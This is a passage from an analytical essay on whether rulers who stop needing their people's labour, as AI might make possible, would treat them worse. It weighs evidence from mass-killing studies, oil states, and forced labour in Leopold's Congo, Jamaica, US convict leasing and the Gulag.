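Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on countries between 1960 and 2007, then on ethnic groups within countries. Mass killing was more likely where oil made up more of GDP and in countries that produced diamonds. It was less likely in countries that traded more and in those with higher GDP per head, which they took as a sign of more productive labour. The link with democracy was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for these other factors. Ethnic groups were more likely to become victims if their home region produced oil or diamonds, or had good soil.

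These results fit the model, but they could have other explanations. Hoeffler (2016) reviews this research in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* and declines to call any of the findings causal. Atrocities make countries poorer, so low income may be a result of killing as well as a reason for it. Anderton and Brauer cite an estimate that output per worker falls by about 10% after a genocide begins and is still down ten years later. GDP per head is also an imprecise measure of β, because oil income raises it without making anybody's work more valuable.

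Hoeffler also objects that the data include killings by rebels as well as governments. Opposition groups have killed more civilians in Africa than government forces and militias have, and a theory about what rulers gain by killing doesn't obviously explain that.

Other researchers disagree about whether resources matter at all. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant link between resource income and genocide from 1960 to 1999. Querido, who studied only killing by African governments, found more of it where there was oil or riverbed diamonds. Oil may also make governments more repressive for reasons outside this model.

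Even if the link is real, it could have two explanations. Oil might make it worth getting rid of the people who live on top of it. Or it might pay for an army, so that the government no longer has to care what civilians think. The ethnic-group results seem to me to favour the first explanation, since the victims tended to live where the wealth was.

Studies of rebel armies, which also vary in how much they need civilians, give some support to the second explanation. Hoeffler describes work by Salehyan, Siroky and Wood, who found that rebels funded by foreign governments had less reason to win over the local population and treated it worse. A separate study by Wood found no such effect when the money came from gemstones or drugs. If not needing civilians were enough on its own to make rebels treat them worse, both kinds of funding should have had that effect.

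The evidence on threat looks stronger than the evidence on need. About 93% of the mass atrocities committed between 1900 and 2013 happened during wars within states. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that governments were more likely to kill civilians en masse when they faced guerrillas, especially if the guerrillas were strong and had active civilian support. The civilians were feeding and hiding the guerrillas, so the government had a military motive to kill them. But civilians may also have backed the guerrillas because they already feared a massacre, and Hoeffler notes that the statistics can't separate the two explanations.

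The model also assumes that a winner can kill after the war and still have peace. A study by Uzonyi and Hanania of all civil wars from 1946 to 2006, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018), casts doubt on this. Mass killing during a war was followed by longer peace, since it left the opposition less able to fight again. But killing that began after the war brought fighting back sooner, because it created new grievances without weakening the opponents' ability to fight. A ruler with a reliable drone army might not have to worry about renewed fighting.

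Evidence from Rwanda bears on the model's assumption that survivors gain when there are fewer people to share with. *The Legacy of Political Mass Killings* (2013) compares villages that could pick up a radio station inciting the 1994 genocide with villages that couldn't. Where the broadcasts led to more killing, households had higher living standards six years later. Some neighbours of the dead may have gained land. But the country as a whole lost heavily. Anderton and Brauer cite an estimate that GDP fell by 58% in 1994 and took 17 years to recover to where it would otherwise have been. The ruler in the model cares about total income, so the national loss is more relevant, and it is a reason not to kill as long as the economy depends on people.

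None of these countries had a β anywhere near zero, so the bottom rows of the table rest on the algebra alone.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, β stands for both what a person's work is worth to the ruler and what that person can produce for themselves. AI would make these two values differ. A farmer whose wheat costs more than machine-grown wheat is useless to the ruler but can still eat the wheat. If the ruler left farmers alone on their land, neglect might mean poverty rather than famine. But if the ruler took the land for solar panels, the farmers would lose their food too.

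The model also counts every unit of income the same, whether it goes to a starving family or to a ruler with more than they could ever spend. But people who are comfortable and expect to stay that way don't usually risk death for a 40% chance of becoming rich. A ruler could therefore buy peace for much less than the formula implies, and a richer ruler would miss the money less. I think this is the best reason to regard the thresholds as too low. The argument applies only if the ruler believes that people who have been paid will stay peaceful.

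The model treats the weaker group as one army that decides together whether to fight. Anderton and Brauer describe a different model, by Vargas, in which individual civilians choose whether to support either of two armed groups competing for territory, and both groups kill civilians to weaken the other. Similarly, a ruler might kill people who have no hope of overthrowing the government because a foreign power or a rebellious general might still find them useful.

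The model also leaves out the effort and resources that killing takes. Governments and rebels in Africa attacked civilians more where the logistics were easier, for instance where there were more roads, according to a study by Zhukov of 80,000 violent events that Anderton and Brauer summarise. In Bosnia and Rwanda, leaders struggled to get regular soldiers to kill civilians and recruited thugs instead, some of them straight from prison. Machines would make killing easier and remove the recruiting problem. But when the gain from killing is only 1 unit out of 510, even a small remaining burden is enough to prevent it.

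A ruler's conscience would add another reason not to kill, or a benefit from seeing people fed. Where the selfish gain is close to zero, even weak moral concern would decide the matter. A doctrine that certain people must disappear would count in favor of killing and could be just as decisive. Harff, whose work Hoeffler also reviews, found that genocide was most likely under autocratic governments whose elites held an ideology that excluded some group or were from an ethnic minority. A ruler who believed in such a doctrine might kill people who were useful and harmless, and a fall in β would only reduce what the ruler lost by killing them.

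In the model, foreign governments only set rules about minimum shares and killing. In reality, they can also threaten sanctions, arm one side or take in refugees. An open border would change the result considerably, because a ruler who wanted people's land but gained nothing from their work could let them leave.

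## What states that live on oil show

A government that sells oil can pay its bills without taxing anyone's work, so oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what rulers do when they stop needing their people's money. The test covers only money, because every oil ruler still relies on human soldiers and police.

### What oil money changes

Economists call income *rent* when it far exceeds the cost of producing whatever earned it. A *rentier state* lives mainly on such income. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the theory of rentier states to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy noticed that an oil government could grow without taxing its citizens, and could use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation," reversing the American colonists' slogan.

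Taxes are expensive to collect from people who think they are being robbed, so a ruler who depends on taxes has a reason to offer roads, courts and perhaps a parliament in return for willing payment. *A political economy of human rights* (DeMeritt and Young, 2013) applies this logic to violence. When a tax-funded government kills or jails people, the victims stop paying taxes, and those who hear about it pay less willingly. A government funded by oil loses little revenue this way, and it has money for police and guards.

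Not everyone accepts that taxation forces rulers to bargain with their people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever made people demand that rulers account for their spending. Heavy taxes led to revolts there, but the revolts didn't turn into pressure for democracy.

### Oil and violence against citizens

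DeMeritt and Young studied 141 countries from 1977 to 1999. They scored each government from 0 to 8, with higher scores for more killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They counted a country as an oil exporter if fuel brought in more than a third of its export earnings. They adjusted for factors including democracy, income, population, war, violent protest and the previous year's score.

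An otherwise typical country that exported oil was about 10 percentage points more likely to score 4 or above. Nearly all of that increase was in scores of 4 and 5, and the chance of the worst score rose by only 0.1 points. The increases were larger between the lowest and highest fuel incomes per person in the data (17 points for a score of 5 and 3.7 for a score of 8), but few countries have fuel incomes near the top of that range.

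Oil was associated with more repression, mostly of moderate severity. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers avoid the most severe repression because it provokes severe resistance later, and oil doesn't protect them from that. If they are right, fear of revolt still restrained rulers who no longer needed taxes, and a reliable drone army would remove that restraint too. But fear of revolt also gives rulers a motive for repression, and violent protest was associated with more abuse in all of the main results. The study can't show whether repression would rise or fall if that fear disappeared.

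The result is also less solid than it looks. When DeMeritt and Young accounted for the Middle East and North Africa differing from other regions, the link with fuel income per person stayed statistically significant on only one of their three measures of abuse, though the link with exporting oil stayed significant on all three. Their main comparison also relies on differences between countries, and countries with oil may be more repressive for reasons other than oil.

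### Does oil keep dictators in power?

In a study of oil and democracy, Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. We would expect this difference if rulers allow more democracy when they need people's work and taxes, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

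Ross also tried to find out how oil caused the harm. Low taxes seemed to account for about 17% of the effect and military spending for about 6%. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but didn't have more soldiers. Ross therefore found only weak support for the part of the theory most relevant to cruelty, that rulers use oil money to fund security forces.

In a footnote, Ross reports that the effect of oil was no longer significant in a test that removed fixed differences between countries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, built their study around such tests, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic as it rose, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

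Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, replied using the same data. They agreed that there was no curse before about 1980, but argued that this was because foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Haber and Menaldo could not have found this gap, because they studied each country's history without a comparison group. Oil could still have held back a state that became slightly freer after 1980, since other states became much freer over the same period.

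This reply is convincing about the timing, but the effect it finds is modest and depends heavily on which year is chosen as the turning point. A large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the turning point was 1980, and by 4.7 points if it was 1984.

Other researchers doubt that there is a general curse. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find that oil has no robust long-run effect on democracy or civil liberties. Smith and Waldner think the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that oil helps explain why the small Gulf principalities exist as separate states, so counting each one as an independent case of oil-fed autocracy exaggerates the pattern through survivorship bias. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in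 the Political Resource Curse*, report no consensus among researchers on the curse, but they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers the reverse case, in which the oil runs down and rulers start to need their people again. It tracks 36 countries past their peak year of production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among oil producers.

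Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and protests and competitive elections increased soon afterwards, but killings and torture by government agents didn't change for ten years, then fell sharply. If rulers spared people just because they needed their taxes, the violence should have eased when revenue fell. The delay fits better with people first gaining some power over the government and then using it to protect themselves. This suggests that being needed by a ruler doesn't automatically protect people.

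### Four oil countries

Averages hide enormous differences between oil states. The table compares a small African dictatorship, a Gulf monarchy, a democracy that found oil late, and Indonesia, which was an oil-funded dictatorship in the 1970s and became a democracy after 1998. The income figures are adjusted for local prices. Equatorial Guinea's comes from Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Equatorial Guinea* (2026). The other income figures and the child death figures are rounded from recent World Bank and United Nations estimates.

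| Country | Income per person | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Political killing and imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | $17,600 | about 70 | Frequent detention of opponents; torture |
| Saudi Arabia | about $70,000 | about 6 | Long sentences for critics; state agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 |
| Norway | about $100,000 | about 2 | None |
| Indonesia | about $16,000 | about 20 | Some Papuan independence activists in prison; killings of civilians in Papua |

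Equatorial Guinea is a strong example for pessimists about AI. It is slightly richer per person than Indonesia, yet its children die at more than three times the rate. Freedom House's *Equatorial Guinea* (2026) describes oil wealth concentrated in the president's family and security forces that torture people with relative impunity. The oil boom of the 1990s also ended a brief political opening. According to BTI, a German index of political change, oil money let the government buy off opposition figures and block the influence of foreign agencies pressing for democracy.

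Equatorial Guinea's worst killing happened before it produced oil. Francisco Macías Nguema, who ruled from 1968 to 1979, killed tens of thousands of people and drove perhaps a third of the population abroad, even though the economy depended on cocoa and the labourers who picked it. His nephew, who overthrew him and still rules, has had far more money and has killed far fewer people. Oil seems to have added neglect, since the government could have afforded enough clinics but didn't build them.

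Indonesia's record is also mixed. While he had oil money, the dictator Suharto was generous to villagers he wanted to keep quiet but murderous to people who resisted him. In the 1970s he used oil money to build more than 61,000 primary schools, and child mortality fell by more than half during his rule. In the same decade his army invaded East Timor, where tens of thousands of people died. Mass killing had also happened years before the oil boom, when the army and its allies killed about half a million supposed communists in 1965–66.

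According to Ross's figures, fuel exports made up under 6% of Indonesia's economy by 1995, compared with 34% of Saudi Arabia's. Suharto fell three years later in a financial crisis. The order of events fits the theory, but the crisis would have shaken any government.

Citizens of oil states do not always live in misery. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries, and few Saudi children die young. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", and use this to predict what governments funded by AI would do. The claim is plainly false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most Venezuelans did become poor in the 2010s, but that was when the country's oil income collapsed. For decades before that, oil had helped pay for a fairly stable democracy.

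Saudis lack freedom much more than they lack money. Sanad's *Freedom House* reports that Saudi Arabia scored 9 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in 2026, hardly better than the 5 that Freedom House gave Equatorial Guinea. Two governments can be almost equally repressive even if only one of them leaves people to die of preventable diseases.

### Gulf citizens and Gulf migrants

In the Gulf, being useful to a ruler does not protect people. Migrant workers build the towers, clean the houses and drive the taxis, yet they are treated worse than citizens. Most citizens who have jobs work for the government, often in posts that the state could do without. Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026) finds that Qatari citizens are among the wealthiest people in the world, while the noncitizen majority has no political rights, few civil liberties and little economic opportunity.

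The state needs migrant workers as a group, but it can replace any one of them within weeks. Until Qatar completed reforms in 2020, many of these workers there couldn't change jobs or leave the country without their employer's permission. They still can't form unions, and employers have little reason to bargain with workers who can be deported if they strike. In August 2022, when workers in Doha protested over months of unpaid wages, the authorities arrested dozens and deported some of them.

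Migrants do have one protection that citizens lack, which is that a government can easily send them home. If robots took over the building sites, Gulf governments would presumably stop issuing visas and send the workers back. That would be a disaster for families in Nepal or Bangladesh who live on the wages, but nobody would have a reason to kill the workers.

Gulf rulers give a lot to citizens they hardly need. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019) argue in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* that rulers share oil money with each group in proportion to the trouble it could cause. In Qatar, where oil and gas rents exceeded $30,000 per person in 2014, a ruler can make citizens so comfortable that revolt isn't worth the risk. Algeria and Iraq have too little oil money per person to do this, so their rulers have more to fear and rely more on repression.

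Saudi Arabia's behaviour in 2011 fits this account. As uprisings spread through the Arab world, the king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. If he did this because he feared an uprising at home, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have needed to.

Cammett and colleagues also consider history important. Some Gulf rulers had reached settlements with merchants and leading families before the oil came, which made their promises to share it believable. A custom of sharing might outlast the threat that once supported it. The study can't separate the effect of custom from the effect of threat, and its evidence concerns how rulers treat private businesses, not how often they jail or kill people.

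These states also limit the sharing to citizens, and rulers decide who is a citizen. Kuwait has long had a large stateless population, the Bidoon, whom it excludes from most of the benefits. Since 2024 its government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands more people, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage. Officials say they are correcting fraud and enforcing a ban on dual nationality. Whatever the motive, the state saves money on each person it excludes, and it loses no worker or taxpayer it depended on.

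### Where oil is a poor guide to AI

Oil has never freed a ruler from needing soldiers or workers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and one of the best-equipped armies in the region, but in late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and exports stopped. Soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and the regime collapsed. Some oil rulers have since tried to rely less on their own subjects by hiring foreigners. Bahrain recruits police from abroad, and Moroccan soldiers long guarded the president of Equatorial Guinea. Drones would reduce rulers' reliance on their subjects much further. The record of oil states may therefore understate how cruelly a ruler who didn't need his people at all could treat them without losing power.

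Rulers who live on oil also need foreigners. American companies developed Equatorial Guinea's fields, and every exporter needs buyers. But buyers haven't reliably restrained these rulers. Bader and Daxecker (2015), in *A Chinese Resource Curse?*, found that between 1992 and 2010 states that depended on selling oil to the United States had worse human rights records than those that depended on China. Their explanation is that the American relationships began before human rights were part of US foreign policy, and lasted long enough for the resource curse to take hold.

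The most hopeful difference is that oil often arrived in countries whose politics were already settled. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it struck oil in 1969. Brazil's rules for sharing offshore royalties give some towns a windfall more or less at random. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) found that this money helped sitting politicians get re-elected only where institutions were weak. Guyana's recent oil discovery hasn't fundamentally transformed its politics, according to *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll).

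AI would likewise bring new money into long-established institutions in most rich countries. But Norway is a weak test, because most of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, so its government still needs taxpayers. Timor-Leste is harder for the pessimists to explain. It is poor, became independent only in 2002, and depends on oil and gas more heavily than almost any other country, yet it has stayed a democracy. Voters there can still remove politicians who have had little need for their taxes.

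## What forced labour shows about needing people and hurting them

Being needed does not reliably protect people from cruelty, even when those in power cannot do without their labour. King Leopold II of Belgium needed Congolese villagers to gather his rubber, yet his agents took their families hostage and cut off people's hands. Sugar planters in Jamaica could not run their mills without slaves, yet for a century they worked many of them to death.

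Being needed didn't protect forced labourers from cruelty because, like the Gulf's migrant workers, they were essential as a group but easy to replace individually. The five-step argument doesn't distinguish between how much a ruler gains from people's work and how hard each person is to replace.

### The overseer's calculation

Suppose a master is deciding whether to drive his workers harder. Each of them would produce ΔY more per year, but each one's chance of dying in a given year would rise by Δm. If a replacement costs C, the harsher regime pays when

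ΔY > Δm × C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that longer hours bring in an extra £5 per worker each year and raise the yearly risk of death by 5 percentage points. The master then profits from longer hours if a replacement costs less than £100. His need for labour makes the extra hours worth more to him, which encourages cruelty, and only the cost of replacing workers protects them.

A master's reason to work slaves to death and his financial reason to keep them alive both depend on the value of their work. The economist Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, points out that in a well-organised slave market, the price of a slave is roughly the value of what the slave will produce over a lifetime, minus upkeep. If the work became worthless, the price would fall to nothing, and the master would lose both reasons.

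### Leopold's two countries

Leopold was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo as his personal colony. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, which gave all adult men the vote after a general strike in 1893 (richer and better-educated men got extra votes). In the Congo he answered to no parliament. His character can't explain why he treated the two peoples so differently, since he ruled both. Nor can a lack of need for the Congolese, since he relied on their labour for his colonial fortune.

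The invention of the pneumatic tyre around 1890 created a huge demand for rubber, which grew wild on vines in the northern Congo. Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect it in two river basins, and held a majority stake in both. According to Lowes and Montero in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, the companies' agents counted the men in each village and demanded about 4 kg of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. Meeting this quota took men in one district about ten days out of every fourteen.

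Armed sentries enforced the quota. The companies recruited them from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to hurt the villagers. Sentries whipped or killed men who brought too little rubber, or held their relatives until the men brought more. They also imprisoned chiefs, including 44 in the area around one post in July 1902.

Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove that they hadn't wasted it. A soldier who had used a bullet for hunting had a reason to cut off a living person's hand. This didn't help rubber production, since people with one hand gather less rubber, but the men at the top cared about ammunition and the soldiers cared about avoiding punishment.

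Gathering rubber took little equipment or training, so the companies could increase production only by getting more work out of people. They lost no money when a villager died, because they had never paid for him. European agents also earned more when they delivered more rubber, so they had little reason to care whether a village could still produce any in ten years. Abir's original contract was for 30 years and Anversoise's was for 50, but by 1905 there was almost no rubber left.

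Nobody knows how many people died. Lowes and Montero repeat an estimate of 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. But nobody had taken a census beforehand, and Leopold had much of his colonial government's archive burned before he gave up the Congo. The estimate also includes deaths from before the companies arrived in 1892 and from the 14 years after they left. Many people died of hunger and disease rather than violence, though the rubber quotas contributed to both, because men collecting rubber in the forest couldn't tend their fields.

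The campaign against Leopold began with Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk at a Liverpool company that traded with the Congo. He noticed that the company's ships brought back rubber and ivory but took out little except guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who collected the rubber. In 1903 the British consul Roger Casement travelled through the rubber districts and gathered testimony. One witness said sentries had shot the witness's father and cut off the mother's hands while she was alive.

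Morel founded the Congo Reform Association in 1904 with Casement's encouragement, and missionaries supplied photographs of mutilated people. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry, probably hoping it would clear him, but it confirmed much of what the critics had reported. Belgium took over the colony in 1908 and paid him for it.

The Congolese could not punish Leopold for what he did to them, but foreigners and the Belgian parliament could, because he depended on them for recognition and money. The campaign against him was only part of the reason the rubber terror ended. The rubber companies Abir and Anversoise had already left in 1906, partly because of the criticism and partly because the rubber had run out. The Belgian government that replaced Leopold also kept using forced labour, making villagers grow cotton, coffee and palm oil.

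Some of the damage outlasted the demand for rubber. Lowes and Montero compared people just inside the old company borders with people just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the two sides should have been similar beforehand. A century later, people inside had less education, less wealth and worse health. Their village chiefs were also 35 percentage points less likely to have won an election, probably because the companies had replaced uncooperative chiefs with obedient ones whose families stayed in power.

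### When Jamaican planters could no longer buy Africans

Jamaica's planters paid for their workers, but for most of the eighteenth century the price was too low to make the planters take care of them. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, finds that it generally cost more to raise a slave on the island than to buy one from Africa. A child had to be fed for years before doing any field work, and might die first. Planters brought in about 575,000 people over the century, but the slave population grew by only about 250,000.

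According to Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy*, one in three new arrivals died within three years. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, reports that about half of enslaved women in the mid-eighteenth-century British Caribbean had no children, compared with 10% in the United States. Morgan blames this mainly on poor food and the work of growing sugar.

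Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807, for reasons that had little to do with the planters' interests. After that, a Jamaican planter who worked an enslaved person to death could replace them only with someone already in the Caribbean. This made replacement more expensive without making labour less useful, so it is close to an experiment on whether planters treat enslaved people better when replacing them costs more.

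The slave population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, according to *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (Higman, 1986). In Jamaica, deaths exceeded births by a growing margin from 1817 to 1832.

But *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022) shows that these totals mislead. The last Africans to arrive were growing old and dying, and no young adults were coming to replace them. Among people born in Jamaica, births had caught up with deaths by the late 1820s, and far more young children survived. Ward argues that planters were protecting a long-term investment, since an infant would do no useful work for years.

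Other evidence supports this. Turner (2011) describes how planters, hoping for more births, changed women's work and punishments after 1788, when abolitionists began to threaten the slave trade. Ward (2018), in *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery*, finds that successive groups of Jamaican-born adult slaves were taller between 1788 and 1838, which suggests that they had eaten better as children. The heights come from runaways held in workhouses, who were more likely than other slaves to be from towns, so Ward checked them against estate records.

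The opposite happened on the Mesopotamia estate. Its owner, Joseph Foster Barham, was appalled by the slave trade and stopped buying Africans in 1792. With fewer new men, his managers sent more women into the cane fields. Brasenose College's *Research Sketch* reports that women who arrived after 1792 had a 55% to 75% higher risk of death than women who had arrived earlier. In *Surviving slavery*, Forster and Smith found no such increase for men and estimated that constant field work shortened survival by around 30%.

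So making workers harder to replace can also hurt them. When Barham stopped buying people, he lost more from each death, but also from each hour a woman spent out of the fields. In the overseer's calculation, both C and ΔY rose. Ward's figures, which cover the whole island, suggest that the protective effect was usually stronger, at least for children. Mesopotamia was one estate, but its unusually detailed records track individuals rather than averages.

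It's also hard to know how much of the improvement came from closing the trade. By Sheridan's rough calculations, the yearly excess of deaths over births in Jamaica had already fallen from 3.6% of the slave population in the early eighteenth century to 2.0% at the end of the century, when imports were at their highest. From 1823 the British government was also pressing the colonies to treat slaves better. The statistics are weak throughout, because Sheridan worked backwards from imports and occasional population counts, and Higman warns that the later registers missed births and deaths.

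### Renting people instead of owning them

After the Civil War, southern US states rented out their prisoners, most of them black, to mines, railways and plantations. A slaveholder in 1860 might have paid well over $1,000 for a healthy young man and would lose that money if he died. A company that rented a convict had no such investment, and if he died it "simply 'rented' another one", according to *Convict Leasing in the South* (Who Built America?).

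In 1883, a southern delegate to a conference described the difference. He said a slaveholder could afford to take care of a good slave, but nobody owned the convicts. Matthew Mancini's history of the system, *One Dies, Get Another*, takes its title from the delegate's remark.

Leased convicts died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing. At the Coalburg mine in Alabama, a county health officer reported 90 deaths per 1,000 prisoners in 1895, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System*. Historians usually put the death rate among American slaves in the mid-nineteenth century at around 30 per 1,000 a year. The true gap is probably wider, because the figure for slaves includes infants and old people, while convicts were mostly working-age adults.

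Some of the gap must come from the work itself, because most slaves had worked on farms, and free miners died in coal mines too. Some of the most shocking figures should also be read with caution. Digital History's *Convict Lease System* (2019) states that a quarter of all black leased convicts died in 1873. Abolition Notes' *The Convict Lease System*, from 1893, repeats a newspaper report that 10% of the prisoners in one camp died each month. At that rate 72% would have died within a year, so the report may describe an epidemic rather than a normal month.

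The state also profited from finding more prisoners. Alabama got 10% of its revenue from leasing convicts in 1883 and 73% in 1898, and kept the system until 1928. A government that earns so much from prisoners has a strong reason to jail people for trivial offences such as vagrancy, and southern governments did. In Georgia, the system ended partly because companies had bid the price of convicts up to the wages of free workers, so using prisoners no longer saved money.

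### Output and punishment in the Gulag

Stalin's government wanted its labour camps to supply timber and gold and build canals in places where few people would work voluntarily, and also to punish supposed enemies. These aims often conflicted, and the government did not consistently put production first.

Camp officials tied food to output, which may have made strong prisoners work harder. Prisoners who met their daily target got more bread, and those who fell short got less. Tired prisoners who missed the target grew weaker, fell further short, and began to die.

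In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police shot some 30,000 labour camp prisoners who could have gone on working. Nazi Germany murdered Jewish workers while its war industries were short of labour. In both cases the state killed workers it could have used because its leaders considered them enemies.

Being useful could also keep a prisoner in the camps longer. In 1938 Stalin objected to releasing hard-working prisoners early, because the camps were losing their best workers. The government abolished these early releases the next year.

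A labour shortage did not keep prisoners alive either. According to Soviet secret police records, about a quarter of the prisoners in the main camps died in 1942, when the war had made workers very scarce. Food was scarce too, and the government gave it to soldiers and free workers first. By the early 1950s the recorded death rate had fallen to about 1% a year. The records understate the deaths, because camps often released prisoners who were about to die. The historian Golfo Alexopoulos estimates that at least 6 million people died as a result of the camps, several times the recorded number, but many specialists think this is far too high.

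Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks his former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, arranged an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, arguing that they were no serious danger to the state. Many camps had been costing more than they earned. Most political prisoners didn't qualify, so the government released people it neither needed nor feared and held on to those it still feared. (Beria was also competing for power and had reason to want to look merciful.)

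### Why scarce workers lose their freedom

Domar argues that people force others to work, instead of hiring them, because workers with somewhere else to go are too expensive. For example, if good land is free and a family can grow ten sacks of grain on it, no family will work for a landlord for less than ten sacks, so the landlord makes nothing. If the government forbids peasants to leave, the landlord can take five sacks and leave the family five.

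Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two can. He based the idea on Russia. From the late fifteenth century, its rulers fought long wars and paid their cavalry with estates. The estates were worthless without peasants, who were leaving for newly conquered land in the south and east. Russian peasants were free before 1550 but had become serfs a hundred years later.

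A shortage of workers wasn't enough on its own to enslave them. The northern United States had plenty of free land too, and family farms grew up there because no government tied farmers to landlords. Domar admits that his theory can't explain why serfdom failed to return to England after the Black Death. He suggests that the landlords were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

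In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie found that landlords across 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757 coerced serfs more where labour was scarcer relative to land, although the effect was weaker where labour was very scarce. Since all of these villages already had serfdom, the study is better evidence about how harsh serfdom was than about why it began.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion*, which helped to explain the plague's opposite effects, also predicts which workers employers will coerce. In the model, a worker who refuses a job receives ū − g, where ū is what they could get elsewhere and g is the punishment the employer inflicts before they get away. A larger g lets the employer offer less. This saves the most money when the employer wants a lot of effort, which he would otherwise have to reward. Coercion should therefore be most common in exhausting, low-skilled work and rarer in work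 that takes care or training. The model also implies that trade in slaves makes them worse off, because it moves them to the employers who profit most from working them hard. So even if a slave's resale price gave an owner reason to keep the slave alive, the market could still send the slave somewhere harsher.

Domar's account of how slavery ends is the part most relevant to AI. As a population grows and land runs short, wages fall until a free worker costs hardly more than a slave. Owning workers then becomes pointless, and "they become free provided they stay poor". Robots would push wages down in the same way, by adding labour without adding people. But Domar's landlords still had to hire someone, so wages couldn't fall below what kept a worker alive. If a robot cost less than a worker's food, wages could fall below that level.

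New technology can make workers more valuable. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds, greatly increased the profits of American slavery, as Domar notes. It removed a slow step in processing cotton, so planters wanted more people to grow and pick it. AI could likewise raise the value of workers in any job it can't yet take over. If robots needed a mineral that only people could dig out, a ruler who had automated everything else would have a stronger reason than before to force people into the mines.

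Sheep had the opposite effect in sixteenth-century England. They needed a lot of land and very few workers, so landlords who switched to wool had no use for serfs and evicted many villagers. This led Thomas More to complain that sheep were eating men.

### What would change if machines did the work

If machines had gathered the Congo's rubber, Abir's agents would have had no reason to take hostages or whip men who came back with too little. Machines would also have removed the reason for laws that tied peasants to an estate, arrests to fill coal mines, and rations that starved slow workers.

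Jamaican planters took care of infants, and slaveholders were reluctant to risk an expensive man in a dangerous mine, because the work of enslaved people was valuable. Without that value, the care and the reluctance would also have disappeared.

Violence against people the ruler fears doesn't depend on the value of their work. When slaves revolted in Jamaica at the end of 1831, colonial forces killed around 500 of them, according to Ward. Planters had money invested in these people and couldn't import replacements from Africa, but they cared more about keeping control.

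Whether people would gain or lose if their rulers stopped needing them depends on how those rulers treat them now. A Congolese rubber gatherer would have been far better off if Leopold had had no use for him, provided the rubber companies left him his fields. An office worker in a rich democracy has no quotas or whippings to escape, and would lose wages and the power to strike. Such workers would lose the most if machines replaced them, because being needed has let them bargain, which Leopold's subjects never could.

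## How states have treated people they did not need

Every modern state contains many people who don't work, don't fight and pay little tax, such as pensioners, small children and severely disabled people. Their treatment has varied enormously, even within one country. In 1940 German doctors gassed disabled patients, partly to save the cost of feeding them. Germany now spends about a tenth of its national income on public pensions. If rulers treated people well only because they needed them, these groups would fare badly everywhere.

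### Settlers who wanted land

Some of the worst treatment fell on people who lived on land that others wanted. Patrick Wolfe's *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) built a theory on much the same contrast that Wright drew between settlers who wanted labour and settlers who wanted land. People obstruct settlers who want land simply by staying where they are, and Wolfe called the drive to replace them a "logic of elimination".

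He thought the difference explained why American racial rules treated mixed ancestry in opposite ways. A slaveholder gained property whenever an enslaved woman had a child, so whites counted anyone with known African ancestry as black. Every Native American was a possible claimant to land, so officials tended to count people of mixed ancestry as no longer Native.

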